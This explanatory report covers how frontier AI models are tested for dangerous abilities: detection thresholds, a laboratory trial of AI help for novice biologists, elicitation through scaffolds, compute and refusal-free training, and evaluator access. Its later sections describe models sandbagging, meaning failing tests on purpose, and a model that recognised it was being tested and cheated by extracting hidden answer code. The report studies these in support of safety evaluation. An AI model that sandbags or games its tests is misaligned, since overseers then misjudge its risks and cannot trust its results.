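| Sensitivity above the threshold | True level 8 | True level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 78% |

Even with the better tests, a model one level over the threshold will probably escape notice.

Tests below the threshold don't appear in the formula. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold lies beyond the point where the testers ran out of hard tests, and the chance of missing the crossing is over 80%. Using a second set of tests that is four times as sensitive at the lower levels doesn't reduce that chance.

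Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between severe tests and tests near the level of today's best models, though they give no formula for the split. A team with only severe tests would see no trend until models had reached the threshold, and would then have no time to prepare a response. If it had set the threshold too high, models could do harm before any test detected the danger. A team with only tests near the current level would have to guess where danger is heading from its past estimates. These tend to be too low, so its errors would accumulate and it would be unprepared for a sudden jump. Bova and colleagues also warn against starting late, because the team would have to build the same sensitivity in less time and would know less about how fast the danger is growing.

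The formula also implies that severe tests just above the threshold are never worse than those far above it, at least if they cost the same to build. A sensitivity of 0.5 spread over levels 7 to 10 adds up to 1.5. If the team concentrates the whole 1.5 between levels 7 and 8, it detects a level-8 model 78% of the time instead of 39%, and still detects a level-10 model 78% of the time.

That conclusion depends on ignoring false alarms, as Bova and colleagues do. A safe model just below the threshold may pass a test just above it, by luck or because the test is flawed. Taking the highest detected level as the estimate makes this worse, because a single false alarm can raise the estimate. If 20 tests each have a 2% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 33%. This gives testers a reason to set some tests well above the threshold, where a pass is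 harder to dismiss, which is closer to Righetti's advice.

The single scale is also doubtful because it assumes that tests can be ranked by severity. A model might answer virology questions better than most virologists but be poor at planning an experiment. An attacker needs every step to succeed, so the danger depends on the step where neither the attacker nor the model is good enough. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate. A team can still use their model to see which levels its tests leave uncovered, but can't rely on it for a figure such as a 22% chance of having missed a crossing.

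### A trial with 153 novices

The closest anyone has come to running the trial Righetti described was a study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, on which Righetti was a senior author (an LLM is a large language model, the technology behind AI chatbots). Earlier laboratory studies were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and another with ten. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, tried to get bacteria to produce a marker protein fragment.

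Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI.

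The participants attempted five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three of the tasks formed the core of the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. The researchers set goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

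Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The trial was easier than Righetti's ideal. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy anything, and did the steps as separate tasks. The virus they made can't reproduce by itself. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that an ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work. So researchers can meet the ethical objection by using a harmless virus, but the trial then differs from the real threat.

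Even in this easier form, the main measure proved too hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. There were so few successes in either group that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Bova and colleagues found actual detection rates like these very hard to obtain. Given these rates, the headline result doesn't rule out a doubling.

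The researchers learned more from the easier parts of the trial. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit produces several extra successes when about half the participants succeed, but may produce only one or two when 6% do.

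Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. The estimate suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices some help but not much.

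Computer-based tests have shown larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its original level. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. A developer could still pick whichever kind of study supports the decision it prefers, so there is good reason to choose the test before knowing the result.

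### Why the novices got so little help

How long the trial's result stays reassuring depends on what held the novices back. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help them much. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. If the models gave bad advice, the result stops being reassuring when better models arrive.

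*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. The task begins with choosing the right fragments from a set, which needs a computer but no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them made the right products, so most of the failures seemed to happen during the lab work.

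But many of the 56 had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and that four more chose the right fragments but the wrong method. Only 29 people had a chance of succeeding at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. Some of the others might have failed even with the right fragments and method. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat with current models could show a larger effect.

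Developers should be careful about citing an inconclusive trial as proof of safety. *Reflection's Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or a rival developer's model, Kimi K3. No one did any laboratory work, the result was not statistically significant, and one outlier had a large effect. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. A trial that small can't show this, and comparing two models wouldn't show whether both help more than the internet does.

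### What a demanding trial costs and what it changes

According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, the Virology Capabilities Test (the troubleshooting quiz that o3 did so well on) about $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Cost is therefore a weaker objection to Righetti's proposal than it seemed in 2024, although his full version would be more expensive than this trial. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another AI model to a trial is fairly cheap. The trial also took four people's full attention for more than a year, and Righetti thinks the main obstacle to doing more is a lack of talent, especially people who can run complex operations.

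Time is a bigger problem, because companies usually leave days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last weeks. They published the results in February 2026, six months after the final session, as a description of what AI could do in mid-2025.

Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheap benchmarks that developers run on every model. If a trial later shows that a model is more dangerous than the benchmarks implied, the developer can tighten its safeguards. As he points out, this works only if the developer can reverse the release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model's weights.

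*Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a blog post, relays a proposal that goes further, in which researchers would record in detail how participants used the AI and match their successes and failures to benchmark tasks. Tasks that predicted success in the laboratory could then serve as a cheap substitute for a laboratory trial when the next model is released. The laboratory trial could provide the first data, but only nine of its 153 participants succeeded completely, so researchers would have to rely on results from the individual steps.

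The trial also offers rare evidence of how much a demanding test changes people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results before seeing them. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that virologists were the furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%.

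The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 30 didn't change their estimate and nine raised it. The test cost $1.9 million and shifted the median only slightly, but its results could surprise people, which those of an easy benchmark no longer could.

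Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasters would estimate the risk if a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%. If an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the extra 0.4 percentage points would add $4 billion to the expected loss in a single year. That is enough to justify expensive safeguards, but it might not persuade anyone to halt AI development. To support action on that scale, evaluators would probably need something closer to the full trial, along with evidence about the steps that no laboratory trial covers.

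### When models exhaust a test

A benchmark gets easier as models improve, whatever its starting difficulty. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a search engine, came out in 2023, and models reached human level on it within a year. *Transformer's The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives a faster example. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access. Righetti wrote his argument in August, when a troubleshooting test could still reassure his hypothetical company.

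Developers can rerun a benchmark cheaply on each new model, so it should be better value than a trial if it stays useful for long enough. A benchmark whose main use is to show that models are worse than experts loses that use within months, and the team then has to pay for another.

METR's own tests have run into the same problem. METR measures an agent's time horizon. An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half of the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. In late 2025 METR reported that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, that frontier models could already complete many of them, and that it was building longer ones. By May 2026 it was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

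To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half of the time, known as its horizon, testers need tasks on which it often fails. If a set contains only five very long tasks and an agent passes them all, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as low as about 48%. The testers can then put a lower bound on the horizon, but they can't tell whether it is 20 hours or 200. A lower bound may be enough to show that a danger exists, but a developer can't use it to show that its model falls short of a threshold. Longer tasks would let testers estimate an upper bound too, but they take more expert time to write and check, and they give agents more opportunities to cheat.

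Once models pass every test that could rule a danger out, developers need another kind of argument for safety. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the claim would change from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to "it can't do them under close watch". Evaluators would then test the safeguards, for example by having a team try to get a dangerous answer past them. Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready for this. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that arguments from inability would fail within a year. Reflection was still making such an argument in November 2026, although its model was less capable than those of the leading companies, which may make a small trial easier to defend.

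Evaluators can still write biology tests that the best models fail. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, draws 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives the records that existed at the time and has to choose the next experiment. Its answer is graded against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided, and its score is the share it meets. Biologists verified every task. To keep the test hard, Gamow Labs, the company behind it, reworked any task that a model passed trivially and kept all the tasks private. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria.

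Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints brought out knowledge that the agents had failed to use. An attacker with some training could supply such hints, so a developer could be wrong to take the agents' failure without them as evidence that its model can't yet plan laboratory work.

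## Finding out what a model can really do

The one-sentence hints in Reilly and colleagues' laboratory test are a simple form of elicitation, because they brought out ability that the agents already had. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists other methods, such as writing better prompts, giving the model tools, and generating several answers and choosing the best. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computation would have.

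A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt or a larger budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In one team's test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

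*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a test set-up unless it describes the elicitation. A test result gives a lower bound only on what the scoring measures. METR (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real software problems, and its code passed the project maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR concluded that scoring with such tests overestimates ability, because code can pass them and still be too messy or poorly documented for the project to accept.

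### Prompts, tools and agent software

Prompts are the easiest place to start, since anyone who can use the model can rewrite one in an afternoon. But nobody can try every wording. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a model that reliably gave dangerous instructions when users put the request in an unusual format. People discovered this only after the model's release.

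A scaffold, or harness, is software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, tracking its results and controlling when it stops. Testers can build one without special access to the model, so the work mainly takes engineers' time.

Studies disagree about how much the scaffold affects the score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that one model's accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, varied by up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold changed a model's score by 0 to 8 points, and chance could explain all but the largest differences. However, some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens (fragments of text the model reads or writes) per solved task as others. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the scaffold mainly affected cost. For example,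 Kimi K3 needed 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another.

Starace's 28-point gap is the largest of many, so it overstates the typical effect. The effect also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. The score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites.

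No scaffold seems to be best everywhere. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one software benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software. But in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the same model did about equally well with Claude Code and with METR's simple scaffold. METR suggests that commercial software is built for a human user who checks in, which nobody does during METR's tests.

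Better models might depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Starace predicted the same pattern before running his study, but he found that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. A team can check by trying two or three scaffolds on practice tasks. If the results are similar, its time is probably better used on something else.

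### More computation and more attempts

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised those limits for six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times and could keep submitting new answers within an attempt. In half the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct.

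The table shows average gains in percentage points, except for the HealthBench budget gain, which is in points on HealthBench's own scale. The two kinds of gain overlap, because extra answers also use tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Limit tested | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
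| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the limits were already high. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on these benchmarks when the budget increases from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget hundreds of times larger barely helped. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

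The gains from repeated answers may also be larger than a real user would get. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer was correct, but a user has to know which one to trust. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with feedback on which answers were right, and 9.3 without it. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, but a novice trying to grow a virus may wait weeks to find out, so extra attempts are probably worth less to the novice.

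The evidence for larger budgets is strongest in hacking tests. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. When the institute raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million in later work, the best models' time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, rose from about two hours to 14.

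At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, running each of the 71 hacking tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study five times would cost about $3,550 per model, far less than the $1.9 million laboratory trial, and would need no special access.

Larger token budgets don't always help. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and its time horizon barely changed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also finds that gains diminish and eventually level off.

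### Versions without refusals

A model that refuses a question scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. Developers can train a version that answers everything, often called a "helpful-only" model. Outsiders need the developer to provide this version, unless the weights are public and they can train one themselves.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. It kept its general abilities. The released version had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After this training and extra practice in biology, the retrained model beat the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attributed the biology gains partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. In hacking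 tests, removing refusals made little difference because the original model never refused.

Whether to test a helpful-only version of a model depends on the threat model. If attackers could steal the weights or trick the model into answering, the helpful-only version is the right one to test. If the concern is what ordinary users can get from the released product, testers need to leave the safeguards on.

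### Further training and the gpt-oss experiment

Further training can change a model more than a new prompt can, but testers can do this only with the weights or through a training service run by the developer. In an older study, METR (2024) compared versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks for agents. OpenAI's training after the initial stage had raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR's work on prompts, tools and extra computation raised it only to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance. METR could train the model only through OpenAI's service and thought that full access to the weights might allow much larger gains.

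OpenAI had that access to gpt-oss. It planned to let anyone download the weights and train the model further, so Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the worst case before the release. They imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Then they trained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, producing one version specialised in biology and another in hacking.

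The biology scores rose substantially, though the model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point. The hacking version improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. It completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI cited the results as one reason for releasing the model.

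The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, described o3 as close to the company's High threshold. o3 had already beaten experts on three of four biology tests. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they used little training data and a simple scaffold, so an attacker might get more out of the model. But they did not train rival open models in the same way, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download.

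METR could make only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and it made 17. OpenAI fixed a version of the protocol test that had overestimated performance, and added practice on protocols containing deliberate errors. OpenAI counts nine of the recommendations as adopted. METR's table lists eight as adopted, and METR considers another partly addressed.

The recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed was to publish clear criteria for rating a model as High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance but didn't disclose them. Outsiders who don't know the thresholds can't tell whether a model exceeds one, even after the model gets more training.

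### Too little effort, sandbagging and cheating

Models sometimes fail tasks for reasons unrelated to their ability. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the scoring program marked some correct answers wrong because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR (2024) calls such failures "spurious" and advises testers to fix all of them, even ones that first appear during the final test. If a failure has no obvious fix, testers should try to overcome it on practice tasks but not in the final test, where they may tune the agent to the test questions.

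A model might also do badly on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a hacking test and deliberately fails, so the developer adopts weaker security than it needs. Giving the model more computation wouldn't correct the score if the model used it to keep hiding its ability.

Training the model on correct answers might bring out the hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where people can supply examples, such as known security flaws, but not where the model's ability exceeds theirs. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* says the training might also not work if it needs too many examples, or if the model does better with its own strategies than by imitating people. The post calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

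Models can also recognise tests without sandbagging. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Its misbehaviour was fairly overt, which METR found somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

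Cheating can make a score too high. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same simple scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends heavily on how the testers score the cheating.

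| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

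METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Its conclusion that the model couldn't fully automate AI research may well be right, but METR based it mainly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and very little on the test.

How testers should treat an exploited scoring bug also depends on the threat. The exploit is poor evidence that a model can do a month of research, but it does show a skill relevant to breaking into computer systems. Testers could score the two abilities separately instead of treating exploits the same way for every purpose.

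### What testing cannot rule out

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can show what a model can do. They think evaluations could also assess misuse risk if testers are better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities. Testers can gain that advantage by using helpful-only versions and further training, but they lose it if the weights leak. Attackers have the weights of an open model like gpt-oss from the start, and unlimited time to work on them.

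According to Barnett and Thiergart, extra effort cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have found their full extent. For misuse, testers only have to match what human attackers could achieve, but a model acting by itself might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit. Testers can also overlook a threat altogether.

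To cover the gap with a safety margin, a developer would need to measure how much further work is likely to raise the score on each kind of task. If testers expect a gain of 10 points, the developer can act when the model is still 10 points below the threshold. METR offered its 2024 study as rough evidence for the size of such margins. But a margin based on METR's gain of 8 points would have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo, whose score rose by 66 points with better tools.

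A forecast can also cover part of the gap. METR predicted that modest improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain serious risks. It later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which fitted the earlier trend with a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends also running each test on smaller models to predict how scores will rise with more training.

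Barnett and Thiergart object that dangerous abilities may appear without warning signs, or at the same time as the signs. The trend also depends on how testers elicit the abilities. UK AISI found that, for models from the past year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A forecast based on the smaller budget would have given too late a date for dangerous abilities.

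Margins and forecasts still help against misuse when the developer keeps the weights secure and retests as methods improve, since the developer can then tighten its safeguards if it finds that it underestimated the model. They help much less with open weights, because the margin has to cover every later improvement in technique. They offer little protection against sandbagging, because a model that hides most of its ability could already be well past the threshold.

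### Another month of elicitation or a new test

An extra month of elicitation is worth most when a score is just below the threshold for action. Suppose a developer would restrict a model that passes at least 10 of the 20 laboratory tasks, and the model passes seven. The testers read the records of the 13 failures and find that in five of them the software had cut off a document the agent needed. If they repair the software, the score could rise to 12 and change the decision.

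If the model had passed all 20, more elicitation could no longer affect that decision, and the team would need a test for the next threshold. A new test is also better than more elicitation if the current tasks measure the wrong skill, or if several scaffolds and much larger budgets have made no difference.

Building a new test takes much longer than elicitation work. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that METR's existing tasks took several researcher-years to build. But a team can use a test on many models, while elicitation methods often transfer poorly from one model to the next, as UK AISI warns. So elicitation is the better choice when a release is weeks away, and a new test is better when the decision is a year or more off.

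With GPT-5.6 Sol, it makes sense to work on the tasks themselves. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions would be an easy first thing to try. If the cheating continued, METR would need tasks that are harder to exploit, because a larger budget would only give the model more chances to cheat.

Evaluators have several rules for deciding when to stop:

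- Stop when the remaining failures are real. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's founder describes removing all the spurious failures on practice tasks before running the final test.
- Stop when more computation no longer helps. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, all ten models in the hacking tests were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve can mislead as well, if a time limit stops the model before its budget runs out.
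- Stop where success is cheapest. Irregular, a company that worked with UK AISI on hacking tests, divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes and looks for the budget at which this figure is lowest.
- Stop when the effort matches what attackers could afford. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that follows this rule.

Irregular's rule suits questions about what an attack would cost, but it can lead a team to miss danger. Suppose a $2 run succeeds 10% of the time and a $10 run succeeds 20% of the time. Each success costs an average of $20 with the short runs and $50 with the long ones, so the rule favours the short runs. A team that tried only those would measure a 10% success rate when the model can reach 20%, and an attacker might be willing to pay the extra $30 per success.

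The best rule for misuse tests is to match the attacker's resources, because this ties the testing effort to a threat model and shows when extra attempts stop being realistic. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the hacking version of gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but probably not on a live system without being noticed. The rule is little help in testing a model that acts by itself, because there is no outside attacker to match.

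### Who should pay

Developers should pay for most of the elicitation on their own models. They have the weights and the training systems, they profit from the release, and they already spend heavily on getting good performance. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* attributes the 2 to 4% lead of developers' reported scores over the best open-source results to choices about prompts, computation and selecting answers. In METR's 2024 study, OpenAI's training achieved far more than METR's work from outside. A nonprofit that tried to repeat this work would tie up scarce staff on something the developer could do better.

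Developers have reason to play down their own models' risks, so outside reviewers also need enough independent funding to choose some of the methods, read the records of failed attempts and run spot checks. METR's review of gpt-oss is a useful precedent because it improved OpenAI's experiment without requiring METR to train the model.

Governments and foundations have a stronger case for funding methods that every evaluator can use, such as cheaper ways to predict how a model would perform with a large budget. Developers would probably fund too little of this research, because each would gain only part of the benefit.

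## Access and secrecy

Outside reviewers can check a developer's tests only if the developer gives them access, and developers usually ask for confidentiality in return. Evaluators also keep their own test questions private, leave out details that could help an attacker, and work with governments on subjects that are secret by law.

### Four reasons to keep something secret

Held-out tasks are test questions that their makers keep private so that developers don't train models on them, deliberately or by accident. Gamow Labs kept its whole laboratory test private. The developer is the main party that must not see the questions, so its promise to keep them confidential doesn't solve the problem. Running the test can also leak the questions, because they usually pass through the developer's servers. An evaluator can ask the developer not to store them. It can also publish a few representative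 questions and let a reviewer with no stake in the result inspect the rest. Once the test is too easy for models to be useful, the evaluator can release all of it.

That last step would be a mistake with hazardous content, because instructions for making a pathogen are just as useful to an attacker after the benchmark goes out of date. Evaluators can instead remove the dangerous part before publishing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, recommends publishing one sample question from a biology benchmark, with details such as the name of the virus redacted if they could be hazardous (*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*). Hong and colleagues had less to withhold because their laboratory trial used a harmless virus.

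A developer's confidential information includes its training methods, release dates and internal incidents. Competitors could use much of this information, but it loses value as they catch up, so delaying publication is often enough to protect the developer. If the public needs to know sooner, an independent reviewer can read the material and publish a judgement, or a legislature can demand the material. After Anthropic redacted much of a METR report in November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

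State secrets are different because neither the developer nor the evaluator can agree to release them. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone design a nuclear weapon. The people best able to write the questions work in government laboratories, and the law forbids them from sharing much of what they know. A laboratory can run the test itself and tell the developer only whether the model gave dangerous help and, in general terms, what to block. Nobody outside government can then check the result. The nearest substitute for an outside check is a second reviewer with a security clearance who doesn't answer to the laboratory, such as an inspector or the staff of a legislative committee.

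An organisation can have several reasons for keeping a test secret, so it helps to ask which one it is relying on. A company that calls a biology test too dangerous to publish can still show it to biosecurity specialists with no commercial interest in it. If the company refuses, it may be more worried about competitors or embarrassment than about the danger.

### What each side gives

After its first pilots, METR still had no formal arrangements or access commitments from developers (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*). By 2026 it was negotiating written agreements, with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, developers that give access get outside confirmation of their safety claims, independent methods and extra expertise.

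The clearest example of this exchange is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read their internal models' raw chain of thought, the unedited text a model produces while working on a problem. They also supplied non-public information, including trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

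The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, although METR had needed a company's approval to publish under some earlier agreements. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to correct errors or add information. METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, says the companies had no editorial control. That is true of METR's conclusions, but a company that chooses which facts can appear still influences how well METR can support those conclusions.

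METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions. Readers who trust METR can infer that the published evidence is a fair guide to what was redacted. But METR alone judged what was important, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

The agreements also let a company leave silently at any time before it approved non-public information for the report. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

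METR disclosed all of these terms itself and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A commenter on METR's post concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right for the pilot, which any company could leave without public consequences. This may be changing, since Anthropic has publicly committed to embedded outside evaluators and would now find it more awkward to withdraw.

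### More access, less disclosure

From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 staff, though the interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a few items. METR then gave the company a report of about 100 pages.

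Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. The report states that METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

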